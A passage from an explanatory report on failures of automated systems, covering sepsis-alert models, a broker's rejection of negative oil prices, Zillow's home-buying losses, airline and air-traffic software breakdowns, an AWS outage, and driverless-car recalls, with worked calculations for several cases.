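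| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise in the share. But having fewer healthy patients cannot create new alerts. If none of the patients who left had an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores among those already there.

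The University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses were reporting too many alerts. Singh chaired the committee that made the decision. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter he co-wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explains that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient in 2019 often had a bacterial infection, but one in April 2020 might well have had a virus. This is a concept shift, and it came on top of the change in the hospital's mix of patients.

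Neither publication measured whether the extra alerts were wrong. Many may have been for patients who really were in danger, since COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, and over a quarter of patients hospitalised with it in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even then, staff who already knew a patient was very ill had little use for a prompt to follow a routine designed for bacterial infections.

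The model was easy to switch off because a person still decided on treatment after seeing the score. Nurses noticed the problem, and a committee had the authority to act on their complaints. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh said that many hospitals around the country seemed to have had the same rise in scores, and that even well-resourced ones can handle only a limited number of alerts. A hospital without such a committee would have had to rely on its staff to judge which alerts to ignore.

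### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can fit it to data from their own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, a newer international definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition had not existed when it developed the first model.

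*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the original and updated versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The updated version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the updated version flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the original. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

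These figures treat a whole visit as one prediction and count a success if any score crosses the threshold before sepsis begins. But staff see one score at a time, and when each score was judged separately, it took between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports an even wider gap at another hospital, with an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

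The new version is clearly better than the old one, but many hospitals have not switched. According to Epic's figures for August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and over 100 organisations were still using the original. All four systems in the 2026 validation had fitted the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to hospitals that skip this step. The data also come from 2023 to 2025, after the emergency, so they cannot show how the model would perform in another epidemic.

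### Oil below zero

On 20 April 2020, an American broker's software did not show customers a price, unlike the sepsis alerts, which gave staff too much to look at.

The main US oil futures contract obliges anyone who holds it at expiry to take delivery of oil at Cushing, Oklahoma. Lockdowns had cut demand for fuel, and storage at Cushing was nearly full or already reserved. The day before the May contract expired, holders with nowhere to put the oil began paying others to take it. The contract closed at minus $37.63 a barrel.

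Interactive Brokers did not let customers keep that contract so close to expiry, but they held two others that paid out in cash based on its price. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), when these prices went below zero shortly after 2 p.m., the system that distributed market data rejected them as errors. Customers could not see the true price, place an order at a negative price, or enter an order to close a losing position.

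The broker's own protection failed for the same reason. Its software normally sold a customer's positions automatically when losses had used up the deposit. But the system that valued accounts never received the negative prices, so it overstated the value of the affected accounts, and the software did not try to sell.

A second flaw had let some customers take on far too much risk earlier that day. To open a position, a customer needed a deposit equal to the smaller of two amounts, the contract's value or the broker's standard requirement of $8,462.50. A full-size contract covers 1,000 barrels, so at a price of P dollars a barrel,

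deposit = the smaller of 1,000 × P and 8,462.50.

Once oil fell below $8.46, the deposit shrank with the price. At $2.50 it was only $2,500 per contract, so the money that would normally support one contract supported more than three. Anyone who bought at that price and held until the close lost 1,000 × (2.50 + 37.63), or $40,130, per contract, 16 times the deposit. The rule makes sense if a price can never be negative, because the buyer then cannot lose more than the contract is worth. The price feed and the deposit calculation therefore both relied on that assumption.

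The case was foreseeable. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the main contract trades, sent notices about negative prices on 3, 8 and 15 April, and the last offered firms a chance to test their systems. In a statement carried by FinanceFeeds' *Interactive Brokers*, the broker said it had tested extensively and begun changing its code but could not finish in time. Seventeen days is a short time to change a live trading system, and hurried changes can cause accidents, as at Knight Capital. But the broker could have stopped customers from opening new positions in the expiring contracts until its software was ready. It later adopted a similar rule for a contract's last five trading days.

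Interactive Brokers paid 272 customers a total of $82.57 million, an average of about $300,000 each. It also paid a $1.75 million penalty, which the CFTC reduced because the broker had cooperated. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. Other firms also had trouble with negative prices. According to Finance Magnates' *As US Oil Prices Turn Negative, How Did Brokers Respond?*, MetaTrader, a platform that many brokers use, was not designed for them, and the broker Trading 212 suspended the contract.

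A filter that rejects negative prices is a hard limit, and usually a good one. At Citigroup in 2022, such a filter would have caught the default price of −1. The filter at Interactive Brokers failed because its only response to a negative price was to discard it and continue running. It could have frozen new orders and alerted staff to check the price with the exchange, which had been warning that prices could go negative.

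### How Zillow bought houses

Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, publishes an automatic estimate of what each home is worth. In 2018 it began using such estimates to buy homes through a service called Zillow Offers. Owners could ask for a cash offer and avoid months of viewings. Zillow then made repairs and relisted the home. From February 2021 its website estimate served as the first offer on many homes, although people inspected the property before the sale went through.

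The offer depended on a forecast of what the home would sell for three to six months later. In simplified form,

offer = forecast resale price − repairs, holding and selling costs − target profit.

Suppose Zillow forecasts that a home will sell for $400,000, expects $30,000 in costs and wants a $10,000 profit. It offers $360,000. If the home sells for 5% less than forecast, Zillow loses $10,000 instead of making $10,000. Zillow had aimed to stay within about two percentage points of breaking even, so it had little room for error.

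How long Zillow held a home mattered as much as its price forecast. If market prices drift randomly from month to month, forecast error grows with the square root of time, so a six-month forecast has about 1.4 times the error of a three-month one. A shortage of building workers in 2021 slowed Zillow's repairs and delayed sales, so the company was exposed to this drift for longer than planned.

American house prices first stalled in the pandemic and then rose by nearly 20% in the year to summer 2021. Zillow's home purchases more than doubled in the second quarter and again in the third. GeekWire reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, sold 3,032, and ended the quarter with 9,790 unsold. By then prices were rising more slowly. KeyBanc, an investment bank, looked at a sample of 650 of Zillow's homes and found that 66% were listed for less than Zillow had paid.

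On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. In the third quarter it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it wrote down their value by $304 million. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had not finished buying. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said had far exceeded what the company expected.

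Barton also told shareholders that the profit or loss on each home had swung by about 12 percentage points within a few months. The service sold homes for an average of about $387,000 in the third quarter, based on its revenue and the number of homes sold, so a swing of that size is worth about $46,000 a home.

### Why the accepted offers were too high

A buyer can lose money with a perfectly unbiased model, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a home is truly worth V and the buyer offers V × (1 + ε), where the error ε follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ. The seller knows the home's true value and accepts only a higher offer, so every sale has a positive ε. Half the offers meet that condition, and the average error among them is

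2 × ∫₀^∞ ε × [1/(σ√(2π))] × e^(−ε²/(2σ²)) dε = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

If σ is 5%, the buyer overpays by an average of 0.8 × 5% = 4%, or about $15,000 on a $387,000 home, even though its offers are right on average. The true σ may be higher, because Zillow put the median error of its website estimates at around 7% for homes not on the market. If those errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 10% and the overpayment about 8%, though inspections should have removed some of that error.

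Real sellers demand less than this because they want to avoid the trouble of a normal sale. Suppose they accept anything down to 6% below the true value, and the buyer sets its offers 6% below its estimates. Half of the offers still succeed, but the buyer pays only 2% less than the homes are worth, instead of the planned 6%, because sellers accept only the offers based on estimates that were too high.

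James Smith and Robert Winkler described a closely related problem in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. In their simplest example, three options are equally good and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high, so the chosen option usually turns out worse than estimated.

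They recommended pulling each estimate towards what is typical for similar options, and more strongly when the estimates are noisy. If the homes on a street vary by 5% around their average value and the estimate also has an error of 5%, the buyer should discard half of any difference from the street's average. An estimate 10% above the average would become 5% above it. This corrects for the buyer's own selection, but not for sellers who know something missing from the model's data, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour, so a buyer also has to consider what a seller's acceptance reveals about the home.

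Selection alone cannot explain why Zillow's results changed so fast, because it would cause the same 4% overpayment every quarter. An error that affects every forecast at once, such as missing a turn in the market, has a much larger effect because it also changes how many sellers accept. In the table, sellers are again well informed and accept only offers above the true value, and σ is still 5%.

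| Error shared by all offers | Offers accepted | Average overpayment | Loss per offer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 16% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| None | 50% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% too high | 84% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

(The last two columns are percentages of a home's value.)

Raising offers from 5% too low to 5% too high multiplies purchases by about five and the total loss by 13. A sudden rise in accepted offers is therefore a warning sign, but a company that wants to grow may take it as success. Zillow told investors in August 2021 that the service "continues to accelerate".

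### The part played by managers, and by the market

Barton's explanation that nobody could forecast prices well enough in such a market leaves out some of what happened inside the company. That November, *The Wall Street Journal* and *Business Insider* reported that managers had worried earlier in the year about buying far fewer homes than Opendoor, the largest company in the same business. Employees said that managers then raised offers above the software's figures, in an effort known as Project Ketchup, and gave the company's pricing analysts less freedom to lower the offers.

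These accounts came largely from current and former employees, some of whom had reason to defend their own work. But they fit the pace of Zillow's buying and its openly stated goal of 5,000 home sales a month. They are also compatible with Barton's account. If managers added a few per cent to every offer just as price growth slowed, the increases would have compounded the forecasting error, and the table shows how quickly purchases and losses would then grow. In that case, both the software and the managers' decisions contributed to the losses, and better forecasts alone would not have prevented them.

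Opendoor's results at first suggested that the problem was specific to Zillow. Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter, more than one and a half times as many as Zillow. Its net loss was $57 million, while Zillow's home-buying business lost $422 million before tax. On the day of Zillow's announcement, Opendoor told GeekWire that it was "open for business". Both companies faced the same national slowdown, so differences in their offers, their choice of homes or the speed of their repairs must explain much of the gap.

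Opendoor did worse in 2022, when mortgage rates roughly doubled and home prices fell in many of its cities. It lost $928 million in the third quarter alone, including a write-down of $573 million, and about $1.4 billion over the year. It was still making annual losses in 2024. Redfin, a property broker, closed its home-buying service in November 2022, although its chief executive had told GeekWire that he remained committed to buying homes.

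Barton was therefore probably right that the business carried more risk than its thin profits justified, even for a company that bought more carefully, but that does not excuse Zillow's buying in the summer of 2021. A competent buyer might have approved almost any one of its 9,680 purchases, since overpaying by a few per cent is an ordinary error, but would have been much less likely to approve all of them in three months while repairs were running late. A limit on the number of unsold homes would have forced someone to decide whether to keep buying.

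## Airline scheduling, flight plans and cloud networks, 2022–2025

An automated system can take much longer to recover than it took to fail, because work piles up while it is down. Between 2022 and 2025 this happened at a US airline, in British air traffic control and in Amazon's data centres.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

A severe winter storm crossed the United States just before Christmas 2022. Most large airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest's cancellations continued after the weather improved. The US Department of Transportation later counted 16,900 cancelled Southwest flights and more than two million stranded passengers.

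Airlines use crew-recovery software to repair the crew schedule when flights are cancelled. In the standard textbook version, the software first generates many possible duties, each a series of flights that one crew could legally work, starting from where that crew is now. It then chooses among them. Let c_j be the cost of duty j, let x_j be 1 if the software chooses that duty and 0 if not, and let a_ij be 1 if duty j includes flight i. Let u_i be 1 if flight i has no crew, and K_i the cost of leaving it without one. The software minimises

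Σ c_j x_j + Σ K_i u_i,

while giving each crew at most one duty and making sure that, for every flight i,

Σ a_ij x_j + u_i = 1.

The second condition means that each flight either has exactly one crew or counts as uncrewed.

A plan is useful only if it still fits the facts when the crews receive it. Suppose it takes T hours to work out a plan and tell the crews, and changes that would upset the plan occur at random, λ times an hour on average. The chance that no such change occurs in that time is e^(−λT). If the process takes half an hour, the plan still works 61% of the time when there is one such change an hour on average, but only 5% of the time when there are six.

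The software also depends on accurate records of where crews are. If the records put a crew in Denver when it is in Chicago, the software will assign that crew duties it cannot work. Southwest's aircraft often fly from city to city without returning to a central hub, so the cancellations left crews scattered across the country. Many had to phone the company to report where they were, and some waited on hold for hours.

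Andrew Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the software had worked as designed but that last-minute cancellations had overwhelmed it. It was built to repair future flights and could not fix assignments that had already broken down, so schedulers had to fix those by hand. If cancellations displace 150 crews an hour and schedulers can reassign only 100, 500 crews are waiting after ten hours. Clearing that backlog would take another five hours even without further cancellations, and some crews would reach their legal limit on working hours in the meantime.

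Southwest finally cut its schedule to about a third of its usual flights for several days, moved crews and aircraft into position, and resumed nearly normal service on 30 December. With fewer flights, conditions changed slowly enough for the schedulers to work out a solution.

Southwest put much of the blame on the weather and on too little de-icing capacity at airports such as Denver and Chicago Midway. Casey Murray, president of the pilots' union, told the same committee that pilots had warned for years about the scheduling technology. Both accounts are plausible, since ice caused many of the first cancellations and the scheduling problems prolonged the disruption. In early 2023 Southwest installed an update that could handle past assignments. Delta Air Lines had a similar problem in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers worldwide.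 Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and said that one of its crew-tracking tools could not keep up with the number of changes.

In December 2023 the Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest, 30 times the department's previous record for a consumer-protection case. It found that the airline had failed to give customers adequate help, tell them promptly about cancellations or pay refunds on time. It did not penalize Southwest for its scheduling software. Only $35 million was a cash fine, and in December 2025 the department waived the last $11 million of that, citing Southwest's investment in its operations. Most of the rest of the penalty was credit for compensating passengers, including future vouchers of at least $75 for those who arrive three or more hours late for reasons within the airline's control. The disruption had cost Southwest about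 $800 million before tax in the last quarter of 2022, which gave it a much stronger reason than the fine to improve its software.

### A flight plan with two waypoints called DVL

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England, the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the automatic processing of flight plans in Britain. NATS, the company that controls most aircraft over the UK, uses a program called FPRSA-R to extract the UK part of each plan for its controllers. NATS wrote the first of two reports on how the program handled this plan. An independent panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, wrote the second, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

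A flight plan describes a route as a list of named waypoints, but an airline does not have to list every one. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds the missing European waypoints and sends out a file containing both the airline's original route and the longer list. The FPRSA-R program received the file for this flight at 08:32, four hours before the aircraft was due to enter UK airspace.

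1. In the longer list, it found the points where the flight would enter UK airspace (APSOV) and leave it (SITET).
2. It looked for both in the airline's original route. APSOV was there, but SITET was not, because Eurocontrol had added it.
3. It tried the next waypoint after SITET, which was ETRAT. Eurocontrol had added that one too.
4. It tried the next, DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. It found DVL in the original route, but there the code meant Devil's Lake, North Dakota.
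5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The program could not extract a UK section from that, so it raised a critical exception, an error for which it had no other response, and disconnected itself.

The backup took over, received the same flight plan and also failed, so both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds. Like Ariane 5's guidance units, they ran identical software.

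NATS listed six conditions that all had to be present.

| Condition | In this plan |
|---|---|
| Two waypoints on the route share a name | DVL and DVL |
| They lie outside UK airspace, one on each side | North Dakota and northern France |
| One is close enough to the UK exit for the program to try it | Deauville was the third point it tried |
| The first is in the airline's original route | The airline listed Devil's Lake |
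| The second is not | Eurocontrol added Deauville |
| The true exit point is not in the original route either | Eurocontrol added SITET |

The flight plan was an edge case that exposed a bug. A NATS design document had described how to handle duplicate waypoint names, but programmers at the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left that step out. The fix stops the program from searching the part of the route before the entry point. With that rule, the program would have skipped DVL and tried LGL, the next waypoint on the list, which was in the airline's original route.

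### What 15 million plans could show

FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, about 8,200 a day, without losing both systems. By the rule of three, that record rules out only failure rates above one in five million, or one failure every 20 months at this volume. The tests that followed a major rewrite in 2021 were weaker evidence. The program handled over 400,000 test plans, some with other kinds of duplicate name. If those plans were typical of daily traffic, they could rule out only failures more frequent than about one every 16 days.

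In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the problem plan through the original 2018 software, which sent it to staff for manual handling and carried on with the next plan. This undermined the argument in NATS's preliminary report (2023) that, because neither system had failed before, nobody could have filed such a plan before. The 2018 version had the same bug in its search, but a separate check caught the nonsensical result. The supplier had left that check out of the 2021 rewrite, and NATS had never known it existed.

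A plan like this one would therefore not have stopped the system before 2021. NATS said in an update to its final report that no such plan had reached the earlier versions, but it gave no evidence. In any case, the version that failed had an operating record of less than three years.

### Four hours to find one message

The program's error log did not identify the flight plan that had caused the problem. A separate message switch passed plans to FPRSA-R and removed each one from its queue only when FPRSA-R confirmed that it had finished. FPRSA-R never finished this plan, so each time engineers restarted the program, the switch resent the plan and FPRSA-R stopped again.

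Staff had set up a second queue to hold back new messages and believed this had stopped all data from reaching FPRSA-R. They therefore ruled out a single bad flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault inside the program. Both systems were working as designed, but their interaction caused the problem.

NATS engineers on site first restarted the software at 08:59, then called a specialist who was at home because of the holiday. At 10:12 they agreed that the specialist should come in to restart the hardware, which could not be done remotely. Traffic delayed the specialist, who arrived at 11:47. The engineers called a more senior expert at 11:53 and the supplier at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. Within about 20 minutes, the supplier worked out how to isolate the message.

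Recovery was delayed again when engineers restarted the servers in an order that left the password database unavailable, so the system could not verify a correct password. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. FPRSA-R then processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes.

Controllers had four hours of stored plans when the failure began, but these went out of date as flights changed. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while FPRSA-R processed about 800 in a busy hour. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. It lifted the last limits at 18:03.

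The CAA panel reported no safety incidents, but the disruption affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, and 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours. Some did not get home until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines. NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million.

### Whether the program should have stopped

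NATS argued that stopping was the safest choice. A controller who receives a wrong route may misjudge where an aircraft is going, so the software should not pass on data that might be wrong. The software also had no way to determine whether the fault affected one plan or many. If its own map data had been corrupt, for example, carrying on might have produced hundreds of wrong routes, while stopping set off an alarm that brought in an engineer. The supplier added that dropping a message could cause further errors, because later messages often amend earlier ones.

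The CAA panel accepted that safety came first but concluded that the system should have set the plan aside. A week after the failure, NATS itself had written that removing the one message would have been better, but said the software could not have done so safely. The 2018 version did remove the message when NATS tested it, which is the best evidence against that claim. NATS staff already entered a few rejected plans by hand every day, and they would have had four hours to deal with this one.

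The program could also have checked whether the fault was widespread by trying the next plan. If one plan in five million is faulty and faults are independent, the chance of two or more in a busy hour of 800 plans is about one in 78 million. A second rejection within the hour, from a different flight, would almost certainly mean a fault in the system or its data, and the program could stop then. To meet the supplier's objection, it would have to hold any later messages about the rejected flight for whoever was handling its plan.

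Rejecting an input is safe only if someone notices the rejection. Interactive Brokers' software rejected negative oil prices in 2020 and kept running, which left customers unable to see or close their losing positions. Stopping is risky too. When FPRSA-R stopped, hundreds of aircraft were already in the air, and controllers had to handle them with increasingly outdated information. Whether a system should stop depends on how well the fallback works. Boeing's revised MCAS can switch itself off because pilots can fly without it, but manual entry could replace less than a tenth of FPRSA-R's capacity. Stopping is also a problem for driverless cars that halt in the road during a power cut.

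Passing the plan to the backup is harder to defend. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this. Both the supplier and NATS said that the backup was mainly for hardware failures, and that writing a second, different program would be expensive. NATS does use a second, different program for its most critical equipment, such as radar and radio, but neither company knew of any air traffic service that did this for flight plans. A rule against giving the backup an input that has just stopped the main system would be much cheaper, although the program would still need a way to set that input aside.

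### The review's recommendations

The CAA panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to review how it tests software, where it uses different programs as backups, how quickly skilled engineers can reach a fault, and how soon it warns airlines. It also asked the CAA to consider disruption as well as safety when choosing which systems to audit. The CAA had audited neither the 2018 software nor the 2021 rewrite because it judged, correctly, that neither was likely to create a serious safety risk. As a result, nobody outside NATS and its supplier examined how the system might fail.

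NATS estimated that keeping specialist engineers on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. Based on the panel's estimate of the failure's cost, this cover would pay for itself if it prevented one such failure every four to nine years. But NATS would pay for the engineers, while airlines and passengers bore nearly all the cost of the failure. The panel thought year-round cover might not be justified and suggested extra cover in summer and at other busy times.

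In December 2025, the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) listed 32 of the 34 recommendations as closed. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026), published in June, listed the last two as closed. Some of the closed recommendations have not been fully carried out, because the CAA also counts those that have become part of long-term plans. For example, the government has said it will pursue new powers for the CAA to protect passengers, but the CAA counted that recommendation as closed without a new law. Stronger financial incentives for NATS depend on a pricing decision due in 2028.

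In July 2025 a radar-related fault led airlines to cancel more than 150 flights, although NATS switched to a backup system within about 20 minutes. The CAA said NATS's response had prevented disruption on the scale of 2023. However, the 2025 fault was easier to handle than the 2023 one because the backup system did not share it.

### An empty address record at Amazon

Amazon Web Services rents computing power and storage to other organisations. On 20 October 2025 a fault in its Virginia data centres disrupted services including Snapchat, Signal and several British banks. Amazon published an account of the fault within days, but no outside investigator has published a comparable one.

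The fault began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Computers find it by looking up its name in the internet's address system, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can handle the request. Those machines change constantly, so Amazon automated updates to the addresses. A planner program regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines to use. Three worker programs, each in a different location, independently applied the plans so updates would continue if one failed.

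Before applying a plan, a worker checked that it was newer than the one in use. On 20 October, one worker made this check and then ran into unusually long delays. The sequence below uses invented plan numbers.

| Step | What happened | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow worker checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | 99 |
| 2 | A faster worker applies plan 120 | 120 |
| 3 | The slow worker, relying on its old check, applies plan 100 | 100 |
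| 4 | The faster worker deletes plans much older than 120, including 100 | None |

Deleting the plan in use removed every address for DynamoDB in that region. It also left the records in a state that prevented any of the workers from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. This was a race condition, like the fault in the Therac-25 at Tyler. A system with only one worker would have been less resilient to a breakdown, but the worker could not have overwritten its own newer plan in this way.

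Either of two simple rules would have prevented the empty record. The worker could have checked the plan's age and applied the plan in a single step, so that nothing changed in between, or the clean-up could have skipped any plan that was in use. A hard block on publishing an empty list of addresses for a working database would also have helped.

DynamoDB was unavailable from 2:48 to 5:40 a.m. in Virginia, but other services took much longer to recover. Amazon's system for starting new virtual computers relied on DynamoDB to keep renewing its contact with each physical server. When the database returned, there were so many contacts to renew that attempts expired before the system could finish them and had to be started again, so the backlog grew, as it had for Southwest's schedulers. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so its engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of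 the system. New virtual computers did not start normally again until 4:50 p.m.

Amazon switched off the planner and the workers worldwide, and said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It also promised a new test of how the system that starts virtual computers recovers, and better limits on incoming work when queues grow. During the recovery, automatic health checks had wrongly removed working machines from service, so Amazon said it would limit how much capacity those checks could remove at once. This should limit the damage from a mistaken check even if nobody foresaw its cause.

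## Driverless car fleets and repeated rare situations, 2023–2026

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so when it can't handle a situation it stops, pulls over or contacts a remote worker for advice. These responses are right in most situations but can be dangerous in a few. Because the whole fleet runs the same software, every car that meets the same difficult situation may make the same mistake. The company can also correct every car within days by sending a software update. In the United States, it reports such a safety defect as a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, even though no car goes back to a garage.

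### A misread collision in San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles an hour, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

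Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and published the report in January 2024. At the moment of impact, the software had placed the woman beside the car instead of in front of it, and therefore classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over and clear the road after a side impact, whereas after a frontal collision it would have stayed where it was. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software did not correctly identify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

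Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible unless someone is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. It estimated that the old software would have caused a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. On that estimate, the chance of at least one such crash was 5% to 39% over that distance, and would have been 39% to 99% over 50 million miles.

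California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the company had not shown it the video of the dragging, but Cruise said it had. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, which left Waymo with by far the largest American fleet.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 NHTSA began investigating a Waymo car that had stopped for a bus and then driven around the front of it, close to children getting off.

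The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives Waymo's explanation. The company had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on to clear the road. The rule about priority vehicles was already in the software before the release and had not caused this behaviour.

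Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before the software release that introduced the fault, so those miles provided no evidence about it. Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for a school bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

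Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told the district about the software update. Some may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, but a case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car in Austin stopped correctly that morning, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. The November update could not have prevented this, because the software had stopped for the bus and the error was the remote worker's.

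A remote answer is evidence, and a car can weigh it against what its own sensors detect. Suppose a car's cameras make it 90% likely that the signals are active, and that remote workers answer wrongly 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32.

A car that followed every such answer would drive past an active school bus about one time in three. A second "No" from another worker would cut the probability to 2.4% if the two workers' errors were independent, though both would be looking at the same video. Waiting for the second answer would take a few seconds.

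Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the Waymo car moved and one after it. Waymo told Axios that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. That may be true, but a large fleet would still commit many violations.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator acted because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, but schools close for about ten weeks of that period, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation.

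### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer blocked streets, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

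A short calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for Z minutes between requests and then wait R minutes for an answer. If the remote workers are always busy and can answer X requests a minute, the number of cars equals the rate at which they complete this cycle multiplied by its length:

1,000 = X × (Z + R).

If 20 workers each answer two requests a minute, X is 40. On a normal day, each of the 1,000 cars sends a request about once an hour, for a total of about 17 a minute, and the workers answer nearly all of them promptly. In a power cut, each car sends a request after every five minutes of driving. The wait is then 1,000/40 − 5 = 20 minutes, and 800 of the cars are stopped at any moment.

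Doubling the staff would still leave 600 cars waiting. Cutting the requests to one for every 25 minutes of driving would remove nearly all the delay, and Waymo took roughly this approach. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small. It also said it would send cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. With fewer requests, people check fewer of the cars' decisions on a night when conditions in much of the city are unusual.

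Remote help works best when cars need it at different times. A power cut, a storm or a crowd affects hundreds of cars at once, so a remote team staffed for an average day is too small to help them all.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in.

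The car detected the water but responded wrongly. Slowing down is appropriate for a puddle, and stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision. But driving slowly into water deep enough to carry a car away is not much safer than driving into it fast.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain, the set of conditions in which they may drive. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It then recalled 3,791 cars, although it had no permanent fix, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing one.

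Under a restriction like this, the car no longer has to judge whether the water ahead is too deep, but somebody has to forecast which streets will flood, which is also difficult. The April restrictions were not enough. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Other companies have also had to deal with unusual conditions, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall over smoke in July 2026.

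### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. By November 2026, its cars had entered closed lanes or construction zones at least 24 times.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
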